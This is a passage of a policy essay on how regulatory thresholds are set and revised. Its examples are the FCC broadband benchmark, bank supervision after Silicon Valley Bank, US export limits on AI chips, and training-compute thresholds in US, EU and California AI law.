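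Part of the reason is that the FCC did not always carry out the yearly review. It began no inquiry between August 2012 and August 2014, and the one it opened in August 2016 never led to a report, according to GAO's *Broadband Speed* (2023). In July 2022 the chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, sent her colleagues a draft proposing a 100/20 benchmark, but the agency had not released it by the following spring. The commission had only four of its five members at the time, two from each party. A fifth member, Anna Gomez, gave the Democrats a majority in September 2023. The commission opened the inquiry on 1 November and adopted the new benchmark the following March, with both Republicans dissenting.

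By then 25/3 was well behind the market. According to the Benton Institute's *How the FCC Got to 100/20* (2024), more than 90 percent of Americans had been able to buy download speeds of at least 100 Mbps since 2018, and the median home subscription was 300 Mbps by December 2022. The FCC's *2024 Section 706 Report* (2024) called the increase "long-overdue". The agency looked at what providers offered, what customers bought and what common applications needed. An ultra-high-definition video stream takes about 25 Mbps, so a household watching four at once needs about 100 Mbps.

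However, Congress's infrastructure law of November 2021 had already described places without 100/20 service as "underserved", which the Benton Institute gives as the short explanation for the FCC's choice. The yearly review was supposed to spare Congress from legislating each new speed, but in this case it followed a statute by more than two years.

All three increases came under Democratic majorities. Critics of the 2015 increase said the commission had picked a high number to get a negative finding that would justify more regulation. Six Republican senators pointed out in 2016 that most people who could buy 25 Mbps service chose not to, and that the FCC's own subsidy programme for rural areas required only 10/1 Mbps. Democrats made the opposite complaint in 2017, when a Republican majority asked whether a 10/1 mobile connection should be enough to count an area as served. The commission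 decided in 2018 that mobile service was not a full substitute for fixed service.

The two parties disagree about what the finding means, as well as about the speed. In 2018 the Republican majority reported a positive finding when about 92 percent of Americans had access to service at the benchmark, then 25/3. In 2024 the Democratic majority reported a negative finding when about 93 percent had access at 100/20. Republicans read the law as asking whether deployment was making reasonable progress, while Democrats read it as asking whether deployment had reached everyone, so no choice of speed can settle the disagreement.

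The agency's explanations also varied from year to year. In 2015 it read the word "advanced" as a reason to allow for future needs and justified the new benchmark in dozens of paragraphs. In 2020 it rejected a forward-looking benchmark and explained its decision to keep 25/3 in five sentences. It dismissed a proposal for 1,000/1,000 because few people bought that service, but did not address requests for 50 or 100 Mbps downloads. Officials told GAO that they had no internal measure of when the benchmark should change, and that the commissioners' views were the deciding factor.

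However, Republicans have never lowered the benchmark. The FCC's *Nineteenth Section 706 Report Notice of Inquiry* (2025) asked whether to keep 100/20, and the August 2026 report kept it. The report found that 96.9 percent of Americans had access to fixed terrestrial service at that speed and that deployment was reasonable and timely, according to an FCC release (2026). But it abolished a long-term goal of 1,000/500 that Democrats had added in 2024, and it left out affordability and adoption, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Pleased With Pace of Broadband Deployments* notes.

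The majority argued that a gigabit goal favours fibre over technologies such as satellite, which can't yet reach it. Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, replied that neutrality means holding every technology to the same standard rather than lowering the standard until each can pass. She also cited data showing that fewer than half of satellite users got 100/20 Mbps in 2025, although the report counted that speed as available by satellite to 99.7 percent of the population. Her objection applies to any threshold based on advertised performance, because the measurement can be wrong even when the threshold is well chosen.

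The FCC's slowness did less harm than it might have, because few programmes depended on its benchmark. Federal subsidy programmes set their own minimum speeds, some in statute and some by agency decision. For rural broadband loans, a farm law set the minimum at 4/1 Mbps and required the Agriculture Department to review it at least every two years. The department could change the minimum by publishing a notice, and by 2017 it was using 25/3. Separate thresholds let each programme choose a speed that suited its purpose, but GAO found that they also allowed one agency to fund 10/1 service in an area where another later paid a provider to build 25/3.

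### Bank supervision and Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wanted stricter oversight of banks whose failure could endanger the financial system. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set the threshold at $50 billion in assets. Banks above it had to meet tougher rules on capital and on liquidity, meaning the cash and easily sold assets they hold to cover withdrawals. They also faced regular stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined recession.

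Regional banks complained that the law treated them like global ones. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked Congress in 2015 to raise the $50 billion threshold, and Barney Frank, one of the act's two namesakes, also came to think it was too low. In May 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, and in 2019 it applied a fairly light version to most of them.

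Economic growth explains little of that increase. The US economy grew by about 37 percent in dollar terms between 2010 and 2018, so the formula used for mergers would have produced a threshold of about $69 billion. The rest of the fivefold increase came from a policy change, perhaps a reasonable one, to supervise fewer banks closely.

SVB's assets passed $50 billion in 2017. They tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, from $71 billion to $211 billion. Most of its deposits came from technology companies and exceeded the $250,000 that federal insurance covers, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and they were trying to withdraw another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank the next morning.

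Signature Bank failed two days later and First Republic in May. All three banks had less than $250 billion in assets, but the government judged that the failures of SVB and Signature threatened the wider financial system, so it protected all their depositors. This is strong evidence that size alone no longer separated dangerous failures from the rest at the new threshold.

The Federal Reserve published its own review of SVB's failure in April 2023, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. It blamed SVB's managers first, and then supervisors who had been slow to recognise the bank's weaknesses and to make it fix them. It also found that looser rules after 2018 and less assertive supervision had contributed. Under the earlier rules, SVB would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17 percent short in February 2023. The review said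 stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

Defenders of the 2018 law blame supervision rather than the threshold. SVB had more than $200 billion in assets, and the law already allowed the Federal Reserve to apply stricter rules to banks of that size. Supervisors had also found many of SVB's problems, and 31 of their criticisms were still unresolved when it collapsed. Earlier stress tests might not have helped, because the main scenario in 2022 assumed falling interest rates. Ordinary liquidity rules also don't prepare a bank to lose most of its deposits in two days.

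These points make it doubtful that keeping the $50 billion threshold would have saved SVB. The higher threshold may still have contributed to the failure, because a bank's size category also determined which supervisors it had and how closely they examined it. SVB moved to the team for large banks only in 2021, when it was already growing very fast. Under the old threshold, that closer supervision would have begun several years earlier, when the bank was smaller and its bond holdings were easier to change.

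Total assets were also a poor proxy for the risks that brought SVB down. A bank of the same size with insured household deposits and short-term loans would have been much harder to destabilise. Neither an inflation index nor the number of years since the last revision reveals this kind of error. Finding it requires comparing the banks on each side of the threshold and judging which of them could cause the harm Congress had in mind.

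### Planned adaptation

*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) looked for US programmes that routinely made such comparisons. It used the term "planned adaptation" for a rule only if the government has committed in advance to reconsider it from scratch and makes a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review.

The researchers started with 32 reported initiatives for reviewing existing rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment. They excluded more than half, either because they could not confirm that anyone had carried out the initiative or because it had not led to substantive changes. The excluded initiatives included six official promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of these had been kept. Others changed rules without gathering evidence, or produced evidence that did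 not lead to changes. The highway safety agency, for example, published studies of how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust a rule.

The five remaining programmes covered air pollution, aircraft safety, the safety of medicines already on sale, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. That only five of the 32 remained suggests that a promise to review is a weak predictor of an actual review. It doesn't show how often agencies obey a legal duty to review, because the list mixed statutory duties with voluntary schemes and one-off exercises.

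The air pollution programme is the most developed. Since 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency has had to re-examine its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research and outside specialists check the summary before policy officials consider changing a standard. The agency has often missed the deadline, and some reviews began only after opponents sued and a court ordered them. But the reviews have tightened some standards and loosened others.

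The reviews also led the agency to replace a failing metric. Regulators first measured all airborne particles together because they were worried about visible smoke. When studies linked illness more closely to small particles, the agency switched to measuring those under 10 micrometres across, and later added a standard for those under 2.5. Congress had paid for a ten-year research programme timed to inform the reviews. By contrast, officials kept the MTOPS rating for computers for more than a decade after the Stanford researchers described its faults.

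All five programmes keep the people who assess the evidence apart from those who decide the rule. Aircraft safety shows why. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, and the FAA writes the rules. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after a controversy over the DC-10 airliner's faulty cargo doors in which critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice. The National Academies, a private scientific body, helped assess the evidence in four of the five programmes.

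Where the researchers found planned adaptation, it had generally come from outside the agency. Regulators have understandable reasons to avoid it. They may look indecisive if they change a rule, companies may resist spending money to comply with a rule that could soon disappear, and staff who reopen old rules have less time to write new ones. Interest groups on both sides have also shown little enthusiasm for it. McCray and colleagues suggest that firms may prefer a poor rule to a changing one, and that public-interest groups may fear being outspent each time a rule reopens.

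The idea has since gained some followers. Oye and Petersen helped to organise a 2016 conference on applying it to self-driving cars, synthetic biology and other fields. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) is about that conference. But the idea requires more than most review clauses provide. California, for instance, requires a yearly review of its AI definitions but leaves any decision to change them to the legislature, and NIST's end dates for encryption force a change without ensuring that anyone studies whether the dates are right.

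The merger threshold changes every year without anyone having to learn anything, while the cash-report threshold has neither a review date nor a formula. The broadband benchmark comes closest to meeting the same two conditions, since the law requires a regular inquiry and the FCC collects a great deal of data for it. But it lacks the separation, because the same commissioners interpret the evidence, choose the speed and decide whether the country has passed. Since 2010, the result has changed every time the majority has changed.

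## Export limits on AI chips since 2022

The US Commerce Department has revised its limits on AI chips much faster than agencies revised most of the thresholds described so far. Its Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the first limits in October 2022, replaced the metric a year later and added new numbers in January and November 2026. The limits are aimed mainly at China, and most of the chips in dispute are Nvidia's.

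### The two tests of 2022

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. Exporters calculated the score by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handled. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the example of 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which scores 4,800. Officials reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement worked as a cap.

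Link speed mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for this work, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 GB/s, so officials probably set both thresholds with it in mind.

The rule covered only chips that met both tests, so a chip that failed either one was exempt. About a month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB/s. In March 2023 it announced the H800, a version of its newer H100 with links cut from 900 GB/s to 400. Both ran AI calculations as fast as the original chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication, which left fewer for calculation, but they were still able to train a leading model.

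### TPP and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips outside the 2022 limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 it dropped the link test, as its release confirms. However, in a reply to commenters within the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau says that the link test remains, although the new text of the control leaves it out.

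The rule also renamed the processing score total processing performance (TPP) and defined it more carefully:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, of an operation that multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The 2 is there because the industry usually counts this as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. The 2022 rule instead used the longest bit length of any input or output, which was ambiguous because many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the products in 32 bits. If the 32 bits counted, the same chip could score twice as high.

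For three Nvidia chips working with 16-bit numbers, the formula gives:

- A100: 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992
- H100: 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832
- H20: 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368

Multiplying by bit length stops manufacturers from lowering a chip's TPP by quoting its speed at a different bit length. The A100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is 4,992 either way.

The bureau also worried that buyers would get around a limit on single chips by combining many smaller ones, as computer buyers had done under the old MTOPS limit. So it added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4. If Nvidia divided the design into nine equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 1,759 but the same density, and would still need a licence. If Nvidia divided it into ten, each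 chip would fall below the TPP of 1,600 at which the density test begins to apply, but a buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips.

The two measures together sort data-centre chips bound for China into groups.

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, presumption of denial |
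| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 25 days' notice, licence if officials object |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 25 days' notice, licence if officials object |
| Anything lower | – | No restriction under this rule |

The A100 and H100 fall in the top row, and so do the A800 and H800, because link speed no longer counts. The H20, which Nvidia designed after the revision, has a density of 2.9 and falls in the bottom row. Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800, and above it exporters need only give notice.

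### Chips built to the numbers

Nvidia's products for China show how closely a manufacturer can follow a published limit.

| Chip | Quantity that kept it under | Limit | Chip's figure | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800, H800 | Link speed (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 33% |
| H20 | TPP | 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Performance density | 3.2 | 3.14 | 1.9% |
| L2 | TPP | 1,600 | 1,544 | 3.5% |
| RTX 4090 D (gaming) | TPP | 4,800 | 4,707 | 1.9% |
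| RTX Pro 6000D | Memory speed (GB/s) | 1,400 | 1,398 | 0.1% |

The H20, L20 and L2 each fall just under a different threshold in the 2023 rule. The H20 meets the density limit by using the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with much of the arithmetic capacity switched off. The unused area still counts as chip area, which lowers the calculated density. This wastes silicon, but it evidently cost Nvidia less than losing the market would have.

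Officials had expected chipmakers to redesign chips around the cut-offs. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned that if they did so in a way that still enabled AI, she would control the new chip "the very next day". But Nvidia sold the H20 in China for more than a year before the government stopped the sales.

### What TPP leaves out

TPP measures arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read data from its memory. The H20 can read 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the H100 and about 2,000 for the A100. Higher bandwidth makes little difference in training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, but it matters a great deal for inference, when a finished model answers users.

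To produce each token of a reply, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20, which needed no licence, could read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it could produce at most 4,000/70, or about 57, tokens a second for a single user. The H100 and A100, which did need licences, could produce at most 48 and 29.

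The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because it can then read the parameters once for all of them, and arithmetic becomes the limit. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, and an H20 can do 296 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers, so it can't produce more than about 2,100 tokens a second in total. An H100 overtakes it at about 44 simultaneous replies and can reach roughly 14,000 tokens a second. Real systems fall between these extremes. Long replies, such as those of models that reason step by step, favour the H20 because the chip must also keep rereading its record of the conversation.

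The government had already recognised that memory was important. In December 2024 it restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory on its own, but not of memory already packaged with a processor, so a Chinese company could still get this memory by buying an H20.

### The H20 halt and its reversal

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link speed. The government sent letters to individual companies instead of publishing a rule. Intel told Chinese customers that the limits were 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for links and 1,700 GB/s for the two combined. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the restriction took effect, and recorded a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

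The new limits filled the main gap in the 2023 metric. Nvidia still designed to them, even though the government left them out of the Federal Register. By August the press was reporting its plans for the RTX Pro 6000D, whose memory bandwidth is 2 GB/s below the limit.

The administration reversed the halt after three months and assured Nvidia that H20 shipments could resume, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The H20 had not changed, and nobody had found that its memory mattered less than officials had thought. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth minerals. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales.

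### New numbers for the H200

The next change let in much more powerful chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has been in force since 15 January. It kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory, so it has the same TPP of 15,832, more than six times the H20's.

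This time regulators seem to have set the limits to fit particular chips. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts the MI325X at a TPP of 20,800, only 1 percent below the limit, and Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* describes the rule as a way to allow exports of specific products. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, remained subject to the presumption of denial.

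It is also harder to design a chip to fit this rule. It covers only products that were already on sale in the United States when the rule was published. The total TPP of a product's exports to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received, so a chip made only for China has a quota of zero. Earlier rules took a chip's performance from the manufacturer's brochure, but this one requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment.

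Whether 4,800 was out of date by then depends on its purpose. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected the old "sliding scale" of staying a couple of generations ahead and called for as large a lead as possible. A fixed limit serves that aim well as American chips improve. In 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, defended the H200 decision by saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The computer limits of the 1990s rested on similar reasoning. If 21,000 is treated as the successor to 4,800, the limit doubled about every 18 months, compared with every 14 for MTOPS. The comparison is loose, because chips under the new number still need a licence.

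Technology was at most part of the reason for the change. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) traces it to a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The critical essay *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* also credits the company's lobbying. The government also gained tariff revenue, because the H200 is made in Taiwan and the new policy covered only exports from the United States. The chips therefore had to enter the United States first, where they were subject to a 25 percent tariff. Kessler later pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

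China then limited the trade too. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries under Chinese import licences, in August. Buyers had to keep most of their US-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of chips under the arrangement in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

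### Counting whole data centres

A limit on exports doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in another country. A commenter on the 2022 rule pointed this out, and the bureau replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do. The bureau closed the gap on 19 November 2026, more than four years after the first rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule, which requires a licence to supply advanced chips to some data centres, wherever they are. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H200s. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, these chips would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the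 EU's threshold for AI models.

Unlike MTOPS, the new limit adds separate machines together. It also combines data centres that have been linked to work as one, which gives operators a reason to keep their Chinese customers on separate systems. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. It formally repeals most of a January 2025 rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips and model weights. The government had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that earlier rule, which stayed on the books unenforced for 18 months.

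The timing again had little to do with measurement. Huang had resigned the week before amid allegations that included an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, according to AsiaOne. The Wall Street Journal called the rule the latest sign of the affair's influence on policy, as quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

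### How well quick revision worked

To its credit, the bureau replaced a failing metric in a year, far sooner than officials had replaced MTOPS. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 made this possible by letting the bureau issue rules without a prior comment period or a delay. The bureau argued that six months' notice in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

The revision also made a practical difference. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic capacity, so a training run that needs 10,000 H100s would need about 67,000 H20s, even if the H20s worked together as well as the H100s. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

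Critics of fixed limits can point to the same chips. Nvidia could see from each limit how much performance it could keep, and it offered a compliant product within months. Chinese developers trained strong models on H800s bought legally before the revision, and the billions of dollars they spent on H20s suggest that those chips were also quite useful.

A limit can work even if companies sell chips just below it. Its effect depends on how much performance the designer had to give up to comply. For the A800, Nvidia cut link speed by a third, which customers could largely work around, so the 2022 limit did little. For the H20, Nvidia cut most of the arithmetic performance, which customers needed for training but could often do without for inference. The 2023 limit was therefore fairly effective at restricting training but weak at restricting inference.

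Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,500, well above the American limit of 4,800. Whether this makes the limit too low to defend under the Stanford test depends partly on how easily buyers can get such chips. In June 2025 Kessler estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a third of the number of H200s later waiting in Hong Kong. While Chinese production is this limited, export controls can restrict how much computing power China has, even if they can't keep it from having chips of a given speed.

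The bureau's freedom to act quickly also had a drawback, because outsiders had less chance to review its decisions. The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, before Congress or the public could comment on the change, and allowed them again in July just as easily. The 1997 law on computer exports had slowed sensible corrections, but it also gave GAO a chance to check whether the reasons for a change were true.

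## How training-compute thresholds entered AI law

Chip limits restrict the hardware a country can buy, however its companies use it, while training-compute thresholds apply to AI models. Most of these thresholds trigger legal requirements rather than cap the amount of compute a developer can use.

### The case for a first filter

A regulator who wants to supervise the most dangerous AI models has to pick out a few among thousands, preferably before anyone trains them. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available measure for doing this. Developers know it in advance because they have to budget for a large run, which can occupy tens of thousands of chips. Outsiders can check it, since a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the model's design or data. Training costs also rise with compute. If an H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which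 they call an optimistic assumption, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. A threshold in this range therefore doesn't affect universities or most start-ups.

Other measures track danger more closely than training compute does, but they work badly as a first filter. Tests of a model's abilities come after training and take a lot of work. "Effective compute" adjusts the number of operations for improvements in training methods, but researchers don't agree on how to calculate it, and outsiders could hardly check it without learning trade secrets.

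Hooker (2024) objected in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, to support any fixed number. Known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Better data and training methods let small models outperform large ones. A count of training compute also leaves out the compute used at inference. Hooker also pointed out that neither the US nor the EU had justified its number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

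Some of Hooker's examples are weaker than they appear because they compare parameters instead of operations. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi with 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6 × N × D rule, Llama took 7.2 × 10^23 operations and Falcon 3.8 × 10^24, a gap of about five times instead of 22. Falcon may have been inefficient, but a fivefold saving between two models released seven months apart is still hard for a fixed threshold to accommodate.

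Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, but reply that a first filter only has to keep the dangerous models in the group that regulators examine. This addresses the worry that a threshold will catch safe models, but not the worry that it will miss dangerous ones, since nobody tests a model that the filter missed. Hooker's objection is therefore stronger against a law that has no other way to reach models below its threshold.

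Hooker suggested replacing the fixed number with a percentile of the models released each year, ranked on an index of several measures. The threshold would then adjust automatically, but developers could not know before training where that year's cutoff would fall. Regulators would also examine the same share of models every year, regardless of how dangerous the models were.

### Executive Order 14110

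President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 set the first compute threshold for AI models in the United States. A company training a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations had to tell the government, describe how it protected the model's weights (the trained parameters), and share the results of any red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. The order did not require companies to run such tests or prohibit any activity.

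The order gave no reason for choosing 10^26. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about 2 × 10^25, so the threshold was roughly five times higher. Heim and Koessler concluded that the government meant to catch future models. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above it.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. One model had reached it, by an outside estimate. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this threshold made sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so far more laboratories can build them, and there is less evidence that extra compute makes them more capable. The same order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the homeland security secretary 180 days to report on which types of AI model might help people make biological, chemical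 or nuclear weapons, so the president set the threshold before he had that report.

Officials treated the numbers as placeholders. The commerce secretary was to define the technical conditions and update them "as needed on a regular basis", and the president's figures applied in the meantime. Heim and Koessler thought the figures needed re-examining at least every couple of months. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule that kept 10^26, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The secretary had been free to change both the number and the metric without asking Congress, but the arrangement was weak because the next president could abolish it in a day.

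### The EU AI Act and its 2025 guidelines

Under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025.

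Legislators settled on 10^25 in the final negotiations of December 2023. They chose a lower number than the White House because they wanted to cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. According to Heim and Koessler, Inflection-2 was the only model available in the EU in July 2024 whose developer had officially reported crossing the threshold. Outside estimates also put Google's Gemini Ultra above it, and GPT-4 at about twice the threshold.

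The Act lets a provider whose model crosses the threshold present evidence that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, test results and reach, including whether at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it. This power answers much of Hooker's objection, but the Commission can use it only on models that come to its attention.

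The Commission's July 2025 guidelines filled in details that the Act had left open. They set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that can generate text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Providers have to count the compute they spend on generating synthetic training data, and they should estimate the total before the main training run begins. The guidelines allow an error of 30 percent, which hardly matters because training runs that grow fourfold a year grow by 30 percent in ten weeks.

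The EU counts floating-point operations, while the American texts also count integer operations. This difference could matter more if developers start training models with integer arithmetic, which the EU's text, read literally, leaves out. Heim and Koessler recommended saying just "operations" for that reason.

### California's SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a much more demanding bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Its final text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million.

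Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a detailed safety protocol. The developer could not release the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. The bill's threshold therefore triggered both safety duties and a conditional ban on release. At first, the bill would have applied to no model publicly known to exist.

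The compute number matched the one in Biden's order, and legislators added the dollar amount to exclude small companies. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test would already have been harder to meet than the compute test. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years, the effective threshold would have risen to about 5.7 × 10^26 operations after 4.2 years without any decision by the state, even before the bill's yearly adjustment for inflation.

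The bill required California's Government Operations Agency to update the compute thresholds by regulation every year, starting by January 2027. But as Inside Global Tech noted, the agency could not change the dollar amounts. Once the cost test was the stricter one, the agency could still have narrowed the bill by raising the compute thresholds, but lowering them would have brought in no additional models, even if cheaper ones had become dangerous.

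The March version of the bill also covered models trained with less compute if they were likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). This clause would have kept up with algorithmic progress without revision, but developers had to make a safety determination before training, when they could only guess how well the model would perform. The final bill omitted the clause.

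Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he repeated part of Hooker's argument, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" and that a law covering only the largest models could create false confidence. He also wanted a framework that kept pace with the technology, but the law he signed a year later has a weaker revision clause than SB 1047.

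### An export limit on model weights

The Biden administration used the 10^26 threshold once more in its last week. Its January 2025 rule on the spread of AI chips, now mostly repealed, also required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials would have denied these licences by default for most countries outside a group of close allies, so the threshold would have worked as a cap on the training compute of models exported to those countries.

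The rule exempted published model weights and unpublished models less powerful than the best published one. Like the bottom of the Stanford researchers' range for computer exports, the exemption left uncontrolled whatever foreign buyers could already get. It would have widened automatically as open models improved, but exporters would have needed a way to show which of two models was more powerful. No open model was close to 10^26 operations at the time. Llama 3.1 405B, among the largest, was trained with a little over a third of that.

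### SB 53, New York and Illinois

Newsom signed California's second attempt, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025. It again sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as the original run. Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. SB 1047 would have banned the release of dangerous models, but SB 53 does not.

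The revenue threshold eases the conflict between sparing small firms and covering capable models. Because small firms are exempt from the heavier duties, legislators could lower the compute threshold without burdening them much. But revenue is also a proxy. A start-up can raise billions from investors and train a very large model before it has sold anything, and only the lighter duties apply until its revenue crosses the threshold.

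By outside estimates, a few models, including xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had probably passed 10^26 operations by the time Newsom signed SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July draft, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a frontier model. DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which has 37 billion parameters active for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training V3 therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about one-thirtieth of the bill's threshold.

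The same analysis describes 10^26 as a number of operations per second, but the statute correctly uses it as a total number of operations. Performing 10^26 operations per second would take about a hundred billion H100 chips.

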